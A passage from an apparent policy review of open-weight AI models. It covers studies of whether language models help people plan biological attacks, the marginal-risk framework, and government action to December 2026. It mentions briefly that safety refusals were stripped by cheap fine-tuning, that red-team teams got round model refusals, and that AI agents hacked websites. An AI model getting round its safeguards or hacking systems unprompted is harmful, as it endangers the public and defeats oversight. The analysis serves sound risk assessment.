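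One of the paper's authors later conceded much of the criticism in the discussion under 1a3orn's post. The team had considered including a web-search group but decided against it. The author agreed that including one would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the paper did not establish that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism. But the author maintained that the argument about future models still stood, because a good model is like a cheap expert tutor who can explain an experiment and help when it goes wrong. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years and, if not, to explain why weapons research would be different.

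1a3orn answered that a tutor in biological weapons might be little more useful than a tutor in ordinary biotechnology, since most laboratory questions sound innocent. A closed model would answer those questions too. 1a3orn also thought that someone who could not disguise a question as harmless would probably not manage to make a weapon even with a model's help. This is a strong objection to restricting only open models if most of the useful help concerns ordinary laboratory work. It is weaker if a closed model's developer notices a suspicious series of innocent-sounding questions and suspends the account, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

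Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle. A SecureBio employee pointed out that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, and that readers cannot understand their views without allowing for this. The employee called this a difficult situation, because someone wrongly persuaded by a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret information must publish reasoning that is above reproach, and should pay trusted opponents to examine the evidence it withholds.

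### The controlled studies of January 2024

RAND had already begun a study with the comparison that 1a3orn wanted. In Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 12 teams of three researchers planned attacks. Each team was given one of four invented scenarios, such as one about a doomsday cult. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B", which RAND did not identify. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

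Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1, for unworkable, to 9, for flawless. They scored biological and operational feasibility separately, and Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This penalises a plan with one fatal weakness. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets a viability of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

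| Access | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models combined | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The experts did not consider any of the plans good enough to carry out.

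With only 12 plans, however, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. Judging by the published figures, the margin of error was about one point either way, so the models could have improved the average plan by up to about 0.8 points without a significant result. The make-up of the teams mattered more than access to a model. RAND had added three teams to one of the scenarios, all with a model. Two of them, which had little experience of biology or language models, produced the worst and third-worst plans of all 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's refusals, produced the best. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model. They also noted that the final round of scoring, which its plan had skipped, had lowered the other plans' scores.

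The RAND study is also weak evidence about open release because it tested models with their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it fell back on web search. LLM B refused less, but its refusals still slowed people down. A terrorist with an open model could remove the refusals first, as Lermen and colleagues had done for under $200. The MIT experiment used an unrestricted model but lacked the control group that RAND had, so neither study measured how much an unrestricted model adds to web search.

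OpenAI published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on 31 January 2024. According to the post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, which quotes the study's design, the participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned some of each group to use only the internet and the rest to use GPT-4 as well. All of them worked on tasks from different stages of making a biological threat. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. The post's title overstates this result, since an inconclusive improvement is different from no effect.

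RAND's result was also retold somewhat less cautiously than the researchers had stated it. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might be an overstatement, because the study dealt only with planning. Mouton and colleagues had written that planning an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, and that they had not measured how far beyond.

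Neither study tested whether people could do the laboratory work, which RAND expected to be harder than the planning. That gap limits the studies as evidence of safety, but RAND's expectation supports 1a3orn's point that information may not be the main obstacle. RAND cited a database covering 50 years of terrorist attacks, in which 36 of 209,706 involved a biological weapon, or about one in 5,800. The median number of deaths in those 36 was zero.

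At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the research and concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns. It recommended studying the whole chain of steps from an idea to an attack. Researchers have since begun to do more of this, for example in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). RAND itself has also published a more worried assessment of newer models, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025).

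### Marginal risk in six steps

The demand for a comparison group applies to every kind of misuse. In their Stanford policy brief of 13 December 2023, Bommasani and colleagues defined the quantity to be measured, "marginal risk", as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or to existing technologies such as search engines. They found the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited" for many kinds of misuse, and wanted governments to consider this before restricting open models.

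The following February, Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea into a method adapted from threat analysis in computer security. Many of the 25 authors had taken a side in the dispute over open release. They included Joelle Pineau of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, who had both signed the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness. But the group also included Peter Henderson, one of the researchers who had shown how cheaply fine-tuning removes refusals.

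The method has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, one of which was the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals and online groups alter photographs of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping programs. One automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
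3. Describe the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the pictures, and a non-profit organisation helps several platforms take down known ones. The software itself is already widespread and runs on ordinary home devices.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. People can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and then anyone who gets the resulting model can use it without the skill that Photoshop requires. A closed developer can enforce restrictions, whereas users of an open model can easily avoid them. There had also been several real cases with identifiable victims.
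5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Stopping the spread of general image generators was no longer feasible, because many ran on a phone or laptop. Platforms could still remove models made specifically for this purpose, as well as the pictures. Laws might help, but people can share pictures anonymously or through encrypted messages.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Better safeguards in future models would not affect the ones people already had, and abusers could move to smaller platforms or the dark web.

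Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk in this case, and that defending against it seemed hard. The method can therefore support a case against open release. It also clarifies the example in Blumenthal and Hawley's letter to Meta. Their 96% figure came from a study that predates Stable Diffusion, so it describes the existing risk in step 2. The stronger evidence against open image generators belongs in step 4.

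The other example was the use of AI to find weaknesses in software, where the group judged the marginal risk low in early 2024. Attackers already had automated tools, and the group knew of no case in which someone had successfully used an open model this way. The developer of a closed model would also have trouble telling an attacker from a programmer checking their own code. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to the systems they were protecting. The group listed this last advantage as an assumption that might not hold as models improved.

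Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged that the MIT experiment had identified a threat but had not dealt with the existing risk or provided evidence of marginal risk. They found the same two gaps in the GovAI report's discussion of cyberattacks. Studies of scams with cloned voices and of AI-generated child sexual abuse material were the most complete, addressing every step at least in part.

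Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the six studies were not necessarily flawed, but were insufficient on their own to demonstrate that open models had increased the risk to society. By the same reasoning, incomplete studies cannot demonstrate that the added risk is small. A government still has to decide what to do in the meantime, and the method does not settle who should bear the burden of proof.

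The framework also does not determine whether a developer should publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against the benefits and covers only dangers people have already thought of. The second limitation is serious given the main concern in the GovAI report, that a highly capable model might have abilities nobody had discovered before its release.

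### A baseline that keeps rising

Measuring each release against what is already available can hide a large combined increase in risk. Suppose ten developers in turn publish a model that makes a certain crime 5% easier than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after the tenth release the crime is about 63% easier. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a developer that publishes early makes later releases look safer.

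Closed models and search engines can raise the baseline too. A reader of 1a3orn's post objected to using Google for comparison, assuming that its search already relied on language models. If so, an experiment with a "search only" group would underestimate what AI in general had added, but it could still measure what a particular open model added to the tools everyone had.

Defenders of the measure can reply that the problem lies in the choice of baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allowed analysts to compare a release with a hypothetical situation as well as with the present one. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates deaths from biological weapons by comparing open release with a hypothetical world in which nobody publishes such a model and closed developers have good safeguards. This avoids the problem of small steps because it counts the effect of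 all the releases together.

The right baseline depends on who is making the decision. A single company cannot withdraw other companies' models, so it can reasonably ask how much risk its own release would add to theirs. A government considering a rule for every developer should ask what would happen if none of them published. Many small additions to risk could together justify such a rule even if no single release would. The rule would also have to cover foreign developers, or their releases would keep raising the baseline.

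The comparison also needs to assume realistic safeguards for the hypothetical closed model. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed release is safe, and cited Qi and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If criminals can easily get round a closed model's refusals, publishing the same model's weights adds less risk. The essay's estimate of around 100,000 extra deaths a year would therefore be too high if closed models had poor safeguards, though more people might die overall.

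### What current models reveal about later ones

Supporters of restraint made a simpler objection, already used to defend the GovAI report, that findings about Llama 2 or GPT-4 are weak evidence about their successors. One reader told 1a3orn that anyone arguing against an eventual ban on open models should not rely on the weakness of current ones. Waiting for proof of harm is also riskier with released weights than with products that a company can recall.

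1a3orn replied that the post criticised the state of the evidence and did not claim that future models would be safe. If the case for restraint rested on a forecast, 1a3orn argued, its supporters should defend the forecast directly instead of citing experiments on models they considered harmless. Another reader suggested temporary restrictions while researchers developed better tests. 1a3orn would have worried much less about rules likely to loosen when tests found little danger, but expected regulators to tighten them, which many campaigners wanted.

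Kapoor and colleagues accepted that risk would change as models and defences improved. Their sixth step requires analysts to state their forecasts of these changes, and the assessment can be repeated for each new generation. The strongest answer to the objection is that a developer can test a new model before publishing it, with the refusals removed and a comparison group that has only existing tools. The evidence would then come from that model rather than a weaker predecessor, though the test could still miss abilities that people add or discover later.

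Such a test takes time. RAND's teams had seven weeks to write their plans, the experts then scored them, and the report on models from summer 2023 came out in January 2024. A closed developer can offer a model to the public while the study is under way and restrict it if the results are bad. An open developer that wants the same evidence has to finish the study before releasing the model, which could delay each release by several months.

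## What governments did with the proposals, October 2023 to December 2026

By December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had banned developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. Both had tried milder measures proposed in the 2023 documents, such as reporting requirements and risk assessments. The EU kept its rules, while the United States repealed its own. The United States later began reviewing closed models before release, but the reviews did not cover American open models.

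### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required any company training or planning to train a "dual-use foundation model" to tell the federal government who held the model's weights, how the company protected them from theft, and how the model had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in July. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

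The order's definition of a dangerous model also resembled theirs and gave the same three examples: helping non-experts make weapons, enabling cyberattacks and escaping human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing these abilities. This made sense for open models, because their users can remove the safeguards.

In practice the order required little of open developers, who had to report but did not need permission to publish. It did not adopt Anderljung and colleagues' suggestion of a lower threshold for open models. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted in *From Principles to Rules* that the reporting duty covered only systems more advanced than any then in existence.

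President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

### The Commerce Department's report on open weights

The order also commissioned a study of models with "widely available" weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the study, asked for public comments by 27 March 2024.

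Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, organised a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, which nearly 50 people and organisations signed (Mozilla, 2024). The signatories argued that open models had large benefits, including for civil rights, and that the department should judge their risks against those of closed models, as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a month earlier. They also asked the government to "focus more on AI applications, not models", to promote openness, and not to leave the subject to national security agencies.

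The point about applications is somewhat at odds with the testimony of Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, who had told the Senate in November that he had doubts about regulating only applications. But the letter's wording was milder than LAION's, and people who wanted some rules for models could still sign it.

The department published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out future restrictions, and it recommended monitoring the risks.

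Officials reached this view by asking about marginal risk, as the letter had urged. They accepted that open weights make it easier to remove safeguards, but could not tell from the evidence how much danger this added beyond closed models and existing technology. They weighed that risk against benefits people were already getting, such as outside research, more competition, and the ability to use a model without sending private data to its developer. They also noted that American restrictions would not bind foreign developers, and might lead other countries to build on those developers' models instead.

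The recommended monitoring had three stages. The government would first collect evidence through testing, audits and research, including evidence of how far open models lagged behind closed ones. It would then compare the evidence with thresholds for concern. If a model or class of models crossed a threshold, the government could act, for example by restricting access to weights.

This was a compromise between the two sides of the 2023 debate. The department took its method from the critics of restraint but accepted, as Seger and colleagues had asked governments to, that some future model might be too dangerous to publish. Like them, it did not set the thresholds. Monitoring would give useful warning only if it continued, and six months later Trump revoked the order under which the department had done the work.

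The Biden administration wrote one rule that distinguished open weights from closed ones. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, on the ground that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted export controls on advanced models, without specifying whether publication counted as a transfer. Under the Commerce Department's rule, publication would not have counted as one. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply.

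### What the EU AI Act exempts

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. How the Act treats an open model depends on whether the model poses "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

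| Duty on the developer of a general-purpose model | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
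| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain security | Does not apply, as with closed models | Applies |

The exemption therefore spares smaller open developers only some paperwork, much of which would repeat what they publish anyway. The Act keeps the duties on copyright and training data because, according to its preamble, publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what its developer trained it on.

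To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or limits the number of users. Llama's licence limits the number of users. The Open Source Initiative objects to calling Llama open source, and whether it is now affects which legal duties Meta has.

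A separate clause exempts open-source AI systems (finished tools, as opposed to models). The exemption does not cover systems that the Act prohibits, that are for high-risk uses, or that have transparency duties, such as chatbots. For example, someone who builds an open model into a tool for sorting job applications, a high-risk use, has to follow the same rules as anyone else who builds such a tool.

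Open models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold get no exemption. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights it published in July 2024, so the strict tier already includes an open-weight model. The Act does not forbid publishing such a model, but its developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks. A developer could hardly comply if it published a model that posed a severe risk only a hosted service could control. The preamble notes that compliance may be harder once a model is open, and stresses the importance of telling regulators about such models early. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

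### What the European letters won

The July 2023 paper by GitHub, Hugging Face and four other organisations makes a good yardstick, because it objected to particular clauses.

Its main request was for lighter duties on most developers and heavier ones above a threshold, and the final Act has this structure. The Act also dropped the Parliament's demand that every developer of a foundation model run a quality management system, which would have been hard for volunteers. Developers of open models below the threshold are exempt from the technical documentation, so they do not have to record the computing resources and energy they used.

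The six organisations did not get what they wanted on research. The Act exempts research done before a product reaches the market, but the exemption still does not cover testing in real-world conditions. They got part of what they wanted on public repositories. They had asked the EU to state that posting a model in one does not count as putting it on the market. The preamble says only that posting a model is not in itself a way of making money from it. This keeps the open-source exemption available but leaves open whether posting counts as putting the model on the market.

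LAION's second letter was much less successful, because the Act regulates models as well as applications. LAION had more success with its request for public computing power. In 2024, the EU amended its supercomputing law to create centres that serve AI developers.

Nobody can tell how much of this the letters caused. The governments of France, Germany and Italy, which had votes in the negotiations, jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models in November 2023. The letters probably had more influence on the details, where legislators needed someone to explain how an open-source project works.

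The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, September 2026) argued that the Act may also cover models a company uses only internally. If so, developers can't avoid the rules by keeping a model private, and open developers are at less of a disadvantage than they might seem.

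Harris had wanted developers to be liable for harm from their models, open or closed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that puts such software into its own product is liable for defects in that product. A volunteer group that releases a model would therefore be safe from these claims, while a company that releases one as part of its business might not be.

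### SB 1047 in California

California came closest to enacting an American law on the release of dangerous models. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million.

A developer could not release such a model, whether by hosting it or publishing it, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to assess the model, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and have a written safety plan.

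These duties extended to altered copies, which made them difficult for anyone publishing weights. If someone else fine-tuned the model for less than $10 million, the original developer still had to have taken reasonable care to prevent critical harm from the altered model. Someone who spent more than that, and used enough computing power, became responsible for the new version. Lermen and colleagues had removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals for under $200, so almost all such attacks would have remained the original developer's responsibility.

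Two provisions made the bill more workable for open developers. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, whereas Stuart Russell had proposed a duty to recall any system that broke the rules. The bill also applied the idea of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. An open developer could have complied by showing that even an altered version of its model added little to what was already available, but not by relying on the model's refusals.

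Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against it, but none of the reasons in his veto message was specific to open models. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

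The first objection resembles one that Bommasani and colleagues had made to compute thresholds, that such thresholds miss the image generators people use for sexual abuse. It is less persuasive against SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophes and could leave other harms to other laws.

After the controversy, state bills became less demanding, moving away from liability and towards transparency, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), which compared proposals from California, New York and Michigan. Newsom signed California's bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not let the state block a release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes published safety frameworks of this kind as an emerging consensus, in contrast to 2023, when OpenAI was openly calling for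 licences.

Open-source developers also became better at dealing with legislators. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, reports that in recent California debates developers found clauses that assumed a single company controls a product after release, and got them changed without defeating the bills' safety aims. He adds that this takes legal and technical expertise that many open-source groups lack.

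### The senators' bill of 2025

Blumenthal and Hawley turned part of their 2023 framework into a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced on 29 September 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would prohibit developers from deploying an advanced model in interstate or foreign commerce until it met the safety criteria of a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The testers would attack the model to find weaknesses and could examine its training data and weights. The programme's results would help the Energy Secretary design a permanent system.

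The bill's ban on deployment before government clearance is much the same as the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues had described, though the senators no longer used the word "licence". The bill covers fewer models than the 2023 framework, which named GPT-4 as an example. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, about five times what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4.

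For open developers, much depends on whether publishing weights counts as deployment. A law meant to keep untested models out of commerce would probably cover it, because publishing makes the model available to users in every state and abroad, even though it is not a sale and the developer may never run the model for anyone. If so, a developer would need clearance before publishing, though not before training.

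The penalty would also fall more heavily on open developers. Nextgov/FCW describes it as $1 million for every day that a model operates without clearance. A company that hosts its model can stop the fine by switching the model off, but a company that has published the weights can't switch off other people's copies, so the fine might continue for as long as anyone kept one running. A court might well limit the fine to the days on which the developer itself offered the download, but few companies would want to test this.

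When Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on AI evaluation in 2025, Blumenthal complained that companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). The bill made little progress for a year. In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, citing incidents in which AI agents had hacked public websites. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act before the November elections and had warned against smothering innovation (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

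### Federal encouragement of open models

By then federal policy had come to favour open release. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to the developer but called for the government to create "a supportive environment for open models". The measures included helping start-ups and academics get computing power and promoting open models to small businesses.

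The plan repeated some of the reasons for openness that open developers had given in 2023. Start-ups could use open models without depending on a supplier, organisations could keep sensitive data to themselves, and scientists could do more rigorous experiments. It also gave a geopolitical reason. If the world's businesses and researchers were going to standardise on an open model, the administration wanted it to be American.

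Under the same plan, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. The plan did not settle what should happen if an American developer wanted to publish a model that did badly in those evaluations. That question became more pressing in 2026, although the government first faced it with closed models.

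### Pre-release review in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026). The restriction has since ended. A similar order could not have withdrawn a model whose weights Anthropic had already published. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right "chokepoints".

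In the same month Trump signed an executive order under which the government could get access to certain models up to 30 days before their release. Officials explained the details to AI companies on 4 August. Under the framework, the government asks developers to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for testing, but exempts open-weight models from American developers such as Nvidia, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

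This is almost the reverse of what the institutes had recommended in 2023. Seger and colleagues wanted open releases to be assessed more thoroughly because nobody can undo them. The August framework provides for review of closed models, which a company can still correct or withdraw, but exempts open ones. The most capable American models were closed, so a review of hacking ability would mostly have concerned closed models even without the exemption. That counts in the framework's favour, but it also means that a test of capability alone would have been enough. The exemption matters only if an open model reaches the same level. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

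The review is formally voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system, and industry executives told the Journal that skipping it would be risky. Conner also pointed out in October that the government had not published the framework, which left outsiders unsure which models it covers. Howard had feared in 2023 that licensing would favour the large closed developers. The review, if it counts as licensing, instead burdens those developers and spares their open competitors.

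The exemption covers American models only. In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, news outlets reported that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. Four days later, Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their letter against "premature restrictions". By Slater's count, more than 250 organisations eventually signed it. In August, a group of senators argued in a letter that unpredictable restrictions on American companies gave customers a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

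Washington's enthusiasm for open models appeared to have limits. In August a White House strategy listed 15 technologies critical to national security but left out open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The omission restricts nobody and does not withdraw the 2025 plan.

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented them as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. In early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. If such a developer publishes weights, an auditor could examine how it makes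 that decision, even if the government does not test the model.

### Three bills in Congress

At the end of 2026, members of Congress had three further proposals for regulating the most advanced models. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues in the newsletter Transformer, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None of these powers depends on whether a developer hosts a model or publishes its weights, but they would work differently in the two cases.

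The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with members of both parties on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, that version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and overridden new state laws on auditing and incident reports. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised version relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. An open developer could probably keep publishing models unless the government intervened over a particular one, and the government would have to intervene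 before publication to have much effect.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before release, as Altman had proposed to the Senate in May 2023. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It could be a large change for open models, because the August framework exempts them and a requirement for approval before release would naturally cover publishing a model.

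The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest of the three in Transformer's judgement. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. This suits open models better than most schemes, because the developer still has the only copy when the model is tested. As in 2023, the result would depend on whether the evaluators tested a model with its refusals removed.

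Other parts of the draft suit open models less well. Its sponsors want emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The government could order American companies to stop hosting a published model, but could not reach private copies or foreign websites. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That rule fits an AI agent that breaks into a website unprompted better than it fits a criminal who downloads a model and deliberately uses it for an attack, which is the case Harris and the MIT group had wanted liability to cover.

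Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. The delay matters more for open weights than for hosted models. A regulator that starts work in 2028 can still order changes to a hosted model released in 2027, but weights published before then will stay in circulation.

Licensing the release of weights could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An American appeals court ruled in 2000, in a case about encryption, that the amendment covers computer source code. People cannot read weights and exchange ideas through them the way programmers can with code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but advises legislators to build free-speech protections into any licensing law.

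None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, including Blumenthal and Hawley's. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats will control.

### Where each demand stands

| Demand of 2023 | Legal outcome | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report large training runs to the government | US executive order of October 2023, above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
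| Assess a model's risks before open release | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk; SB 1047 in California | EU duty in force; SB 1047 vetoed |
| License the most powerful models | 2025 Risk Evaluation Act and MONITOR Act, both requiring clearance before deployment or release | Neither passed; voluntary federal review covers closed models only |
| Make developers liable for harm | SAFE AI Act draft, for unintended actions; EU product liability law, which spares non-commercial open source | US draft pending; EU law applies from 9 December 2026 |
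| Control exports of advanced models | Rule of January 2025, which exempted published weights; order to Anthropic in June 2026 | Rule abandoned; restriction on Anthropic ended |
| Stop publishing weights | No ban in the US or EU | US policy since July 2025 encourages American open models |
| Exempt open models from rules written for closed ones | Partial exemption in the EU AI Act, except for models with systemic risk | In force |
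| Judge open models by their marginal risk | Method of the Commerce Department's 2024 report; a clause in SB 1047 | Order behind the report revoked; SB 1047 vetoed |
| Regulate applications and leave models alone | Rejected in the EU AI Act, which covers both | EU rules for models in force |

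## How the claims of 2023 compare with the record to December 2026

By December 2026, it was possible to check several of the predictions made in 2023, though legislators were still arguing about open models. Supporters of restraint had expected that models would soon be able to assist with extreme harm, that safeguards would not survive the release of weights, and that attackers would gain a net advantage. Defenders of openness had expected benefits for safety research and competition. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns hacking, because evaluators can test a model on a simulated network and publish the score. Tests of biological ability are slower, and evaluators keep much of the detail secret.

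### Models that could assist with extreme harm

This prediction was borne out for hacking. For biological weapons it is undecided, although the leading companies now act as if it were true.

In September 2023 Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to expect that models would soon reach the next level of Anthropic's scale of danger. Anthropic first applied the safeguards for that level just under 20 months later, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It said it could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, though it had not established that it could. OpenAI took the same precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as having "High" biological capability, the level at which its rules require extra safeguards. It took the same precaution for hacking in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

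The companies became worried roughly when the 2023 writers had said they might. Their worry is weaker evidence than a demonstration that a novice could make a weapon with one of these models. Without such a demonstration, it is also hard to score Amodei's forecast to the Senate that models might supply all the missing steps within two to three years. Anthropic's stricter safeguards also included better protection of the weights against theft, which is not possible for a developer that has already published its weights.

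The evidence on hacking is firmer. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without human help. They work for Anthropic, but the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also concluded, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that the model was a major advance in exploit development.

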